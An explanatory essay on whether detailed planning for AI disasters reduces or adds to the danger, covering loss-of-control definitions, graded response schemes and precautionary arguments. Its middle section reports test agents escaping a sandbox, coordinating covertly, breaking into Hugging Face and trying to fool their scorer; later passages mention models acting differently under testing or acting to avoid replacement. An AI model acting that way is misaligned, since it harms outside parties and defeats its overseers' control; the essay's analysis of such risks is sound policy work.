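# Planning for AI disasters: whether detailed preparation reduces the danger or adds to it

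## What it means to plan for an AI disaster, and how planning could cause one

Planning for AI disasters means deciding in advance what governments, companies and other bodies will do if an artificial intelligence system causes, or nearly causes, harm on a very large scale. Such disasters include an epidemic from a pathogen that an AI system helped someone design, a cyberattack that cuts off power or banking across a country, and an AI system that people can no longer switch off. Governments already keep emergency plans for pandemics, terrorism and nuclear accidents, and since about 2024 some AI safety researchers have asked them to write similar plans for AI.

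Others object that such plans could make a disaster more likely or more severe. Critics fear that a plan could alarm a rival country that reads it, inform an attacker, end up in the text used to train new AI systems, give someone new emergency powers that they then abuse, or draw effort away from preventing the disaster. Provoked harm is harm that would not have occurred, or would have been smaller, if nobody had planned for it. It is hard to observe because one has to know what would have happened without the plan. For the same reason, it is hard to show that a plan prevented a disaster.

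### The vocabulary

Prevention is action meant to stop an AI disaster from starting. For example, a company might refuse to let an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) move money or open accounts on its own. Preparedness is action taken before a disaster to make the response work better. A telephone hotline is a simple example, if the people who answer it can recognise an AI emergency. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the United States government to set up such a hotline.

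A contingency plan is narrower. It sets out in writing who does what if a particular event occurs. If a developer reported that one of its systems was running on outside computers without permission, for example, the plan might require a named official to convene a named group within two hours to decide whether to warn other countries. The hotline is not a contingency plan, because it serves for any kind of event. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) makes the same distinction in its glossary entry *Preparedness* (2017), which treats contingency planning as one part of preparedness, alongside stockpiles, evacuation arrangements and training exercises. UNDRR's *Contingency planning* (2017) adds that plans need to be regularly updated and rehearsed.

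Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to absorb a shock and recover, whatever the cause. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its patient records can restore them after an attack by an AI system, a ransomware attack by a criminal gang or a flood. Some writers use the word more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 with guidance from over 100 experts, counts "resistance" as part of resilience, and its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying dangerous sequences. Most people would call that prevention, so someone who asks for resilience funding "instead of" prevention may be asking for some of both.

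Loss of control has the most contested definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible". An example would be a system that copies itself to computers in several countries and keeps running on some of them while engineers shut down the others. For loss of control to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting with enough access and permissions to do harm. The threshold is deliberately high, so a chatbot that threatens a user doesn't meet it if its maker can quickly take it offline.

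*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower threshold. It defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The difference matters because a contingency plan needs a stated event to trigger it, and a plan triggered by "loss of control" would start at quite different moments under the two definitions.

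*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme on the difference between cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible". When it is extremely costly, people can still plan to contain the system, remove the threat and then recover. When it is impossible, a response plan can't help, and all the useful work comes earlier, in arranging infrastructure so that regaining control would be costly but possible. On this view, contingency plans suit disasters of middling severity, since they come too late for the worst ones and are out of proportion to mild ones.

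### Four choices inside one debate

People who disagree about planning are often answering different questions. Four of these are whether to plan, in how much detail, how publicly, and how firmly to commit to carrying out the plan.

A government that decides not to plan will still respond when something goes wrong, but it will improvise under pressure. Anyone arguing against planning therefore has to show that improvising would probably work better than a response officials had thought through beforehand, or that the effort of planning would do more good elsewhere.

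Preparation can be as simple as a list of telephone numbers, or much more detailed. Wasil and colleagues wrote out a fictional emergency in which an AI company hands much of its own research to an AI system, and asked what the government could detect at each point. They even included employees who have worries and don't know whom to call. Gruetzemacher goes further and matches grades of severity to grades of response, from closer monitoring of a single system to international shutdowns of infrastructure. More detail gives responders more to work with, but it also gives anyone else who sees it more to react to.

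A ministry can write a detailed plan without publishing it. It can tell the world only that the plan exists, or brief allies and say nothing in public. The worry that plans inform attackers applies only to plans that are published or leaked, and someone with this worry can still want every government to have a plan.

Commitment is the choice people most easily overlook. The usual term in AI policy is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specified action when a predefined condition is met. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically, as when a stock exchange halts trading after a sharp fall, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for human oversight. He reserves escalatory measures, which require a person with authority to approve each step, for a system that works against its overseers. An automatic response is quick and predictable, but a false alarm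 also triggers it, and nobody is in a position to reconsider.

A contingency plan can combine these choices in any way. It could be a secret, very detailed plan that leaves every decision open, or a one-page public promise to shut a system down at a given threshold. These two plans would help in different ways and could do harm in different ways. Much of the evidence about one therefore has little bearing on the other.

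### Precaution on both sides

This argument draws on an older one about risk regulation. The precautionary principle turns the maxim "better safe than sorry" into public policy, and it has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is in the Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong version is in the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity raises threats of harm, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

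In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argued that in the cases that matter, the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including inaction. It forbids steps that create risk until someone has shown them to be safe, and in these cases every available step creates some risk, as does doing nothing. For example, approving a new medicine exposes some patients to side effects, and withholding it leaves others untreated, so the principle forbids both. Sunstein objected that the principle "leads in no direction at all", which is different from objecting that it leads to too much regulation.

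Sunstein thinks so many people find it helpful because they see only some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, and they focus on how bad an outcome would be, with little thought for how likely it is. They also fail to consider how a precaution affects the rest of the system, which he calls "system neglect". He still thinks it sensible to pay to reduce a small chance of disaster, as people do when they buy insurance.

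The legal scholar Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that this is a caricature. He says the strong principle shifts the burden of proof to firms, so that they must research a product's dangers before it hurts anyone, but that it takes account of trade-offs and doesn't demand the removal of all risk. This defense may well work for chemicals and medicines, where it's clear who is proposing the risky activity and who is asking for proof.

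The precautionary principle is much less clear when applied to planning for AI disasters. Someone who wants detailed plans can cite the Rio Declaration and argue that the threat is grave and certainty will come too late. Someone who fears that planning could provoke harm can cite the Wingspread Statement and argue that drafting and publishing a plan itself raises threats of harm, so the planners should have to prove it safe. Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help when both sides are proposing a precaution. Sunstein's more modest advice to take a wide view still applies, which here means estimating the harm a plan would avert and the harm it might provoke, and comparing the two. Much of that estimate has to rest on thin evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". If officials act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless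 or unnecessary, and if they wait, serious harm may occur before any safeguard is in place.

### From proposals to incidents

In July 2024 Wasil and colleagues asked whether the United States government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a loss of control over AI, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. They noted that the government's National Preparedness Report left out AI-related risk. Their recommendations included formal plans for specific scenarios, "triggers" for starting them, and regular drills. They considered the scenarios plausible but did not claim that any was likely. They took this standard from fields such as counter-terrorism, where officials prepare for attacks whose nature and timing they can't know.

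The first long treatments followed in 2025. Somani and colleagues published 61 pages for RAND, an American policy research institute, and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, published a playbook. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would require. It added that managing the risk could still need "substantial advance preparation". Five months later, a large group of AI agents worked together for days outside the limits their developer had set.

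OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The tests ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no open route to the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents exploited flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software, and from 8 July they used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of them and downloaded four private code repositories. The evaluation group METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been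 isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the model chiefly responsible.

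Those numbers should be read with some caution because the investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, OpenAI could redact what they published, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The main sequence of events is not in doubt, since OpenAI itself described it against its own interest.

This was not a loss of control by the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI could shut the agents down within days of noticing them. But it counts against the view that companies can improvise. On 27 June a monitoring tool had raised an alert, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to test agents that were using the message board and probing the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Somani and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that the industry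 had no clear thresholds for treating such an incident as an emergency. A written threshold might have changed the advice. But OpenAI also reports that the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp what the message board meant, and people can make little use of a plan if they don't recognise the event it describes.

Sunstein's point applies here as well. OpenAI runs these tests as a precaution, to find out before release what a model can do and so what safeguards it needs, and the agents attacked another company during a test of this kind. The attack shows that a safety measure can cause the kind of harm it is meant to guard against, which is the part of the critics' case that sounds least likely at first. This is not an argument against testing, and testing is also different from contingency planning.

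After the summer, it was also still unclear how likely the worst outcomes are. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios. It recommends continuing to monitor the abilities that could lead to loss of control and measuring them better, because governments can overreact as well as fail to act.

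People who have looked at the same incidents and the same uncertainty have reached three different positions. Some want governments and companies to plan in detail now, so that they don't have to work out who is in charge in the hours after an AI system escapes control. Others warn that planning could provoke harm, and would limit what a plan contains, who sees it and how automatically it takes effect. The rest would focus instead on preventing the disaster, or on general resilience that helps whichever disaster comes.

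## The case for writing detailed plans in advance

The argument for writing detailed plans has three premises: a serious AI incident is plausible, it may unfold faster than institutions can deliberate, and officials in a crisis tend to use whatever somebody has already written. If all three are true, the plan has to exist before the incident. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* states that the tools and plans for a crisis "must be developed long before that crisis arrives".

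### Whether the premises hold

The first premise only has to be plausible, and its defenders rarely offer a probability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a five per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. The five per cent is an illustration, not an estimate, and the report concedes that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control.

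Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) doesn't estimate the likelihood either, but it gives a reason to expect trouble eventually. It argues that companies and governments have strong economic and strategic motives to use AI in sensitive work and give it wider permissions. At some point, AI systems will have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong, which the paper calls a "state of vulnerability". The cause might be misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, or an ordinary malfunction, so solving misalignment would not be enough. This argument seems right, but it concerns what happens eventually, so it doesn't show that anyone should write the plan this year. The systems the plan is meant for may look quite different from today's.

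The July attack on Hugging Face is better evidence for planning now. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had driven the intrusion "end to end" and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The damage was small compared with the disasters discussed in this debate, but planners now have a real example of this type of event.

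The second premise is that defence against AI agents depends on speed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, came to this view within days. In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), he said that speed would be key and that he believed his staff had caught the attack before the humans behind it became involved. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's test agents, and no human was waiting to take over. Hugging Face had fought them off without knowing who they were. According to Fortune, it had also turned to a Chinese open-source model because the safety guardrails on American models got in the way of its defence. A rehearsal might well have exposed that problem earlier.

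But speed explains only part of what went wrong in July, since OpenAI's staff had also failed to recognise what they were looking at.

Officials had the same trouble in a simulation that RAND Europe ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

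The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They didn't know how exposed their infrastructure was, they depended on the developer's account of its model, and international negotiations were too slow to help. A written plan could have supplied a threshold and a list of vulnerable systems. The officials also couldn't act against a company the state had publicly backed without admitting a failure of their own, and it's less clear that a plan would have fixed that. All the groups played without agreed thresholds, so the exercises can't show how much time a plan would have saved.

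The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from history. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) draws on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. It concludes that governments in a crisis mostly use existing mechanisms, and that attempts to build institutions from scratch afterwards are likely to fail. It recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which diplomats draft in calm conditions and governments adopt when the politics change. Its example is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States led the drafting of a phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before governments agreed to the amendment in 2016.

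That example shows that a draft can go unused for years and still be useful. It shows less about emergencies, because the change in 2016 was a slow political alignment, not a disaster. Three case studies, chosen for their variety, are also limited evidence for a general claim about how officials behave.

The three premises, even if accepted, support having a plan, but not necessarily a detailed one. The case for detail needs a fourth premise, that planners can foresee the incident well enough for the details to fit. Some governments have begun with less specific measures. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services that September. In the United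 States, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that the federal AI Action Plan laid a foundation for responding to incidents but did not specify who would have the authority to do what.

### What the plans contain

Most published proposals try to avoid the need to predict a particular incident by grading incidents. Hospital staff can similarly decide in advance how to sort patients and what to do for each group, without knowing who will arrive that night.

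In their report for RAND, Somani and colleagues cover the work that has to happen before anyone can sort anything, which they divide into detection, escalation and containment. Detection is difficult because researchers don't agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use, and people can modify an open-source model without anyone monitoring them. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also want governments to improve the tracking of computing resources, protect employees who raise concerns, and consider making incident reports mandatory. They want developers to write down how staff should pass worrying reports up the organisation, and to practise the procedure.

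Their advice on containment is less specific. They call for "rapid and flexible" measures and more research, and warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. Containment may also fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Early detection therefore matters most, and a plan that began only once an emergency was obvious would miss the stage where it could do the most good.

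Stix and colleagues concentrate on the grades. They took 12 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature and placed them on two axes. The first is severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly. The second is persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. An AI system that crashes a payment network for an afternoon could score high on severity and low on persistence, for instance. The scenarios fall into three groups:

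- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It stays below the level of economic damage that the United States government uses to mark a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

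The scores are rough. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for both axes, plotted it on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, and say none of the boundaries is exact. But the grades do address a practical worry that people would soon stop listening if officials treated every minor loss of control as an emergency. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines a loss-of-control scenario to include a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that could cover a coding assistant that deletes the wrong file.

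Despite its title, much of the *Playbook* is about prevention in the sense used here. Its practical advice covers a system's deployment context (what people use it for and where), its affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions. It advises operators to allow an AI system only the affordances its task requires. Emergency response plans appear at the end as one of several ways to stop a state of vulnerability from turning into a disaster. Stix and colleagues want those plans to be wide-reaching and easy to enact, but they leave most of the writing to others.

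Gruetzemacher goes furthest in matching responses to grades. Among the cases where regaining control is extremely costly but possible, he separates adversarial incidents, in which a system works against its overseers, from accidental ones. Accidents can also happen slowly, as when people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to do without it. Circuit-breakers suit accidents because the trouble should stop once the systems are disconnected. An adversarial system adapts, so escalatory measures stay in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

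He then sorts both kinds of response into three classes, according to how much of society's infrastructure they interrupt.

| Class | What it involves | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic shut-offs, points where a human must approve |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure such as data centres and networks | Restricting networks and computing power, with international coordination | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, separating parts of a national network |
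| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power or production, as a last resort | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally a poor fit for Class 2, since a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. He proposes that the threshold for moving from one class to the next be roughly proportional to the damage the measures would do. Cutting off a country's data centres would interrupt hospitals, payments and food deliveries, so officials should do it only if the AI system threatens harm on that scale.

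This is a sensible rule, but officials would have to apply it to uncertain reports. Suppose they think there is a one-in-five chance that a system is about to cause damage *D*, and that a shutdown would certainly prevent it but cause losses of *C*. The expected damage without a shutdown is *D*/5, so the shutdown is worthwhile only if *D* is more than five times *C*. The threshold depends on how sure the officials are as well as how bad the incident is. Gruetzemacher asks for extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, but admits officials may be unlikely to get it quickly.

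The plan also covers the period after the shutdown. A contained system may only be dormant, so lifting the restrictions too soon would bring back the danger. Responders have to remove the threat first, and every day this takes adds to the harm from the shutdown. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to secure food, medicine and power supplies in advance. He expects leaders to be more willing to authorise drastic measures if they know the public can survive them, and credible readiness to deter AI systems from attempting a takeover.

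The framework doesn't cover detection or verification, which he lists among its limitations. It begins once somebody has established that an incident is under way and identified its type. He also doesn't discuss how countries would coordinate, though he thinks no single state could manage a major cross-border incident without getting help from other states or violating their sovereignty.

The July attack offers a rough test of these schemes. In Gruetzemacher's terms it was a Class 0 incident, because OpenAI could stop its agents without outside help. His paper from May includes a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent in a data centre exploits many unknown software flaws before its developer shuts it down and moves later tests somewhere more secure. The incident is harder to classify as accidental or adversarial, and the two labels call for different responses. The agents coordinated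 in ways nobody had planned, which he counts as accidental, but they also broke out of a sandbox and into another company, which looks adversarial.

The problem is worse with the scale of warning levels, from 0 to 5, that the Institute for Security and Technology proposes. Level 1 is for warning signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations, while the signs of Level 4 include measurable harm. The July attack began in a controlled evaluation and harmed a company outside it, so a responder could have justified either level. Thresholds are still useful even if some cases fall between them, but a good plan would name the person who decides those cases.

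### Planning for the politics after a warning shot

Other planners focus less on the incident itself than on the weeks and months after it, when governments may be willing to pass laws they would have rejected a month earlier. An AI incident that could have this effect is usually called a warning shot, meaning it is serious enough to change minds but not large enough to be a catastrophe.

In political science, John Kingdon's 1980s theory of "policy windows" holds that policy changes when a problem, a proposal and a favourable political mood, which develop separately, come together. A disaster can supply the problem and perhaps the mood, but somebody has to have the proposal ready. Chatham House makes a similar point about AI. It argues that experts had long understood the risks that led to Chernobyl and the 2008 crash, but governments acted only after each failure had broken down political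 resistance. It adds that it doesn't consider crises desirable.

The most practical advice of this kind is in a memo written for an event in early 2026 and published online after the Hugging Face incident. It advises people in AI policy to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world, as the pandemic was about to that month. The author had asked colleagues what they would do in such a moment and heard little beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew. The author believes there will be no time to think by then, because policymakers in a crisis fall back on what they and their advisers already know.

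Every AI organisation should keep a runbook for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and should update it twice a year. The runbook should list specific tasks that staff can start as soon as a crisis begins. Staff should also use it to work out what they will wish they had done beforehand, such as getting to know the aides who brief the relevant officials. The author expects most organisations to guess the wrong crisis but thinks an imperfect plan is better than none.

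According to the memo, an organisation that declares a crisis too early damages everyone else's credibility as well as its own. But the author expects late declarations to be more common, because fear of embarrassment will make people wait. That may be right, but the memo gives no evidence for it, and one false alarm could make every later warning less believable.

One of the memo's examples also shows a danger in its advice. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States government turned existing reports on intelligence reform into law. It also picked Iraq as an enemy on the basis of history, which the author considers a bad result of the same habit of using whatever is available. If officials work this way, they will use a poor plan as readily as a good one. People worried about AI therefore have a reason to write good proposals early, because others with different aims will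 have theirs ready too.

### What if the warning never comes, or nobody understands it?

Some of the people most worried about AI think this approach relies on an event that may not happen. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a mid-2026 analysis that favours an immediate halt to frontier AI development, lists eight conditions for a warning shot to work. The event has to be likely, early enough, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development as a result, and a workable policy has to be available.

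Most commonly discussed scenarios fail at least one of these tests. A pandemic created with AI's help would be shocking, but scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a chatbot had contributed would be harder still. The public might also conclude that it needed more AI to develop vaccines and watch for new pathogens. People have become used to large cyberattacks, and the obvious response to them is to buy AI tools for defence. The analysis concludes that it is "quite plausible" that no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

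Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that without preparation, people will respond to an AI disaster with confusion, blame the wrong thing or come to see the tragedy as normal. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), she imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it has decided that this would minimise cost and suffering. The news would arrive one hospital at a time, with one blaming a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have moved on. A reader of her essay added an argument from the writer Gwern that people infer that an event was a "warning shot" rather than observe it. If nothing terrible happened, one person sees a narrow escape and another sees proof that the danger was exaggerated.

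These objections are strong against anyone who is simply waiting for a disaster to persuade people, but weaker against planners, because the critics recommend much of the same work. Elmore wants campaigners to explain the danger beforehand so that the public will recognise it and know what to demand. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* does not score its eighth condition, an available policy, but describes it as an area where people in AI governance can have a large impact. The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. The critics want to push for those policies now, while the memo concerns measures that may not be politically possible until something goes wrong.

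*Preparing for a warning shot* argues for planning, while accepting that early writers on AI safety expected no useful warning because they imagined a system that would seem fine until it was too late to stop it. But developers now replace their models often, so a model that expects to be replaced might act too early and fail. Abilities are also uneven, and a system that is excellent at programming could misjudge everything else a takeover requires. As the paper says, none of this makes a warning shot likely, but it makes one more plausible than it used to seem. If people could misunderstand the warning, that is a reason to decide calmly what certain events would mean before panic or self-interest affects the answer.

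The Hugging Face incident is the closest thing so far to a trial of advance planning. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on the incident, notes that little about the hack was new and asks why it made such an impression when earlier warnings had not. The memo's author says some people reported that planning inspired by the memo was "very helpful" in their response. This is weak evidence because the author doesn't say who these people were or what they did differently, and people who found the memo useless had less reason to get in touch.

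Two readers of the memo had seen the advice to keep a runbook, but they disagreed about whether it was time to use it. One wrote that the time was now, because OpenAI had stopped training. The other thought there was already more to be done than most people believed, but that this was nothing like the reaction to Pearl Harbor or Sputnik.

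## The case that planning can bring about what it fears

The argument for detailed plans treats the chance of a disaster as fixed. The disaster comes or it doesn't, and the plan only affects how well people respond. Critics doubt that the two are so separate, and their objections follow five routes:

- Developers train language models on text from the internet, so detailed accounts of AI systems escaping control could teach later systems to behave that way, an effect called self-fulfilling misalignment, for which experiments offer some support.
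- A rival country may take protective measures for a threat and respond in kind, a trap known as the security dilemma, which a simple two-player game can represent.
- A published plan may tell attackers which weaknesses worry its authors most, which makes it an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information.
- Preparation can create dangerous means, such as a stock of a pathogen that a laboratory keeps in order to study defences, or dangerous powers, such as emergency authority that an official later abuses.
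- People may take more risks because they expect the plan to protect them, which economists call moral hazard, or they may spend on planning the effort that would have gone into prevention.

A critic needn't believe in all five risks, and few plans run all of them. A list of telephone numbers, for example, carries no risk of creating a pathogen. Secrecy helps against attackers, but a rival may be more alarmed by discovering a secret plan than by a public one.

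### How much provoked harm is too much

Planning very likely does some harm. Whether it does more harm than it prevents is worth arguing about, and simple algebra can express that claim exactly.

Let *p* be the chance of a disaster if nobody plans, *r* the share of the loss that the plan would avert, and *d* the amount by which planning raises the chance. Without a plan, the expected loss is *p* times the size of the disaster. With one, the chance rises to *p* + *d*, but the disaster does only 1 − *r* of the damage. Ignoring what the plan costs to write and maintain, planning pays if

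(*p* + *d*) × (1 − *r*) < *p*

which rearranges to

*d* < *p* × *r* / (1 − *r*)

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent and the plan would avert 20 per cent of the loss. The limit is then 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 1.25 percentage points, so planning does more good than harm as long as it leaves the chance of disaster below 6.25 per cent. The limit is a quarter of the original chance, and that proportion depends only on *r*. Two people who put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent and 20 per cent can therefore agree on how large a relative increase would be too large.

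This assumes that the plan works as well against a disaster it provoked as against any other, and often it wouldn't. A plan for shutting down an escaped AI system is little use if a rival government, alarmed by the preparations, attacks the data centres. If the plan doesn't help at all with provoked disasters, planning reduces expected harm only if *d* is below *p* × *r*, which is 1 percentage point in the example. If provoked disasters are also twice as bad as the ones the planners had in mind, the limit falls to half a percentage point.

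The limit is especially tight for poor plans. Under the first formula, a plan that averts half the loss would still reduce the expected loss if it nearly doubled the chance of disaster, but one that averts 2 per cent can add only about a tenth of a percentage point to a 5 per cent chance before it does more harm than good. So a vague plan isn't necessarily the cautious choice, because it may alarm a rival as much as a good plan would while averting much less of the loss.

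Nobody has measured *r* or *d* for an AI plan, so the inequality can't settle the argument. But it does mean that critics need only show that planning raises the chance of a disaster by more than a certain fraction, not that it will probably cause one. Planners can answer that a document most people will never read is unlikely to raise the chance by a quarter.

### The asteroid deflection dilemma

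The best-known argument that preparation can create the means of disaster comes from astronomy. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the planetary scientists Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro considered proposals to develop rockets and nuclear explosives that could push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth. They estimated that an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people. But collisions on that scale happen only once in several hundred thousand years, and Sagan and Ostro put the odds against finding such an asteroid heading for the Earth during the 21st century at 5,000 to 1.

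Their objection was that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. They admitted that this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. Asteroids on a collision course are very rare, but harmless ones that pass nearby are much more common. Astronomers then knew of about 100 large asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and among those a suitable one would come close enough about once a century. If astronomers catalogued nearly all of the 2,000 or so thought to exist, somebody might need only a few years to find one.

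Sagan and Ostro didn't trust deterrence to prevent this. They pointed out that Hitler, in the last months of the war, had ordered the destruction of Germany itself. They also worried about careless technicians, and doubted that any international controls could be reliable enough for a threat of this size. Elsewhere Sagan illustrated the danger with a story from ancient Sicily, which Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance* retells. The people of Camarina drained a marsh to improve public health, but the marsh had also protected them from their enemies, who then wiped them out.

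The inequality helps to explain why this argument holds even if misuse is unlikely. Suppose deflection would stop every natural collision, so that *r* is 100 per cent, but could do nothing about an asteroid that somebody had aimed. Then *d* has to stay below *p*, about 1 in 5,000 per century, and few people would promise that for an armed fleet of rockets.

Building the technology early would also bring almost no benefit. A $300 million survey using six telescopes could find over 95 per cent of the large objects within 30 years, and governments would probably then have decades or more to prepare for any that threatened the Earth. The choice was therefore between building now and building later, and *r* was close to zero when measured against building later.

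The survey had drawbacks too, since a catalogue of threatening asteroids would also show which ones somebody could misuse. Sagan and Ostro expected astronomers to see thousands of near misses before one real threat, and feared that a frightened public would demand unnecessary defences. They hoped that accurate orbits and public education would prevent this. Waiting also works badly against comets from the outer solar system, which arrive with only a few months' warning. Comets of all kinds may account for as much as a quarter of the serious danger. Sagan and Ostro conceded the problem, but thought that an adequate defence against these comets was probably unaffordable and would introduce risks that were even less acceptable.

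Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, has since argued in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* that they overstated the danger, mainly because an asteroid makes a very poor weapon. It is slow, easy to see coming and usable only once, and it could ruin the attacker's own country along with the victim's. RAND researchers cited there estimated that an asteroid would take at least months to arrive after somebody decided to use it. Defenders could use the same technology to push it away, and their task would be easier, since a push in many directions will make an asteroid miss the Earth, while hitting the Earth takes precise guidance. Even people who wanted to kill everyone would have cheaper ways to try.

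These points seem right for the near future. Founders Pledge accepts that armed forces sometimes build weapons with no clear military use, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, and that the danger could grow if people settle other parts of the solar system. But the reply mostly disputes the size of *d* and does not challenge the logic of the dilemma. It also provides a useful test for other cases, which is whether the preparation gives anyone a better means of doing harm than they already have.

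NASA didn't wait for a threat before it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide, in September 2022. The impact changed the time Dimorphos takes to circle a larger asteroid by about 33 minutes. In *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence*, Stevenson observes that astronomers know of no asteroid with a real risk of hitting the Earth in the next century or so, and asks who should control the technology now that it exists. The political scientist Daniel Deudney had already proposed a consortium of leading states. NASA's test was far more modest than a nuclear-armed fleet, but Sagan and Ostro had said their argument also covered non-nuclear methods.

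Their advice to wait is harder to apply to AI. People who want plans for loss of control expect an incident to unfold in hours or days, which makes it more like a comet than an asteroid. But the advice still fits the parts of a plan that are dangerous to have and quick to produce. A government can work out now whom it would call and what evidence it would want, and put off building anything that somebody could turn into a weapon.

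### The anthrax letters

The asteroid weapon is hypothetical, but something similar may have happened in the United States in 2001. Less than a month after the attacks of 11 September, letters containing anthrax spores began to reach news organisations and two senators. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), 22 people developed anthrax and five died.

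After seven years of investigation, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's institute for research on infectious diseases, which develops defences against biological weapons. He had died by suicide in July 2008, as the FBI was preparing to charge him, so the case against him never went to trial. The Justice Department closed the investigation in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

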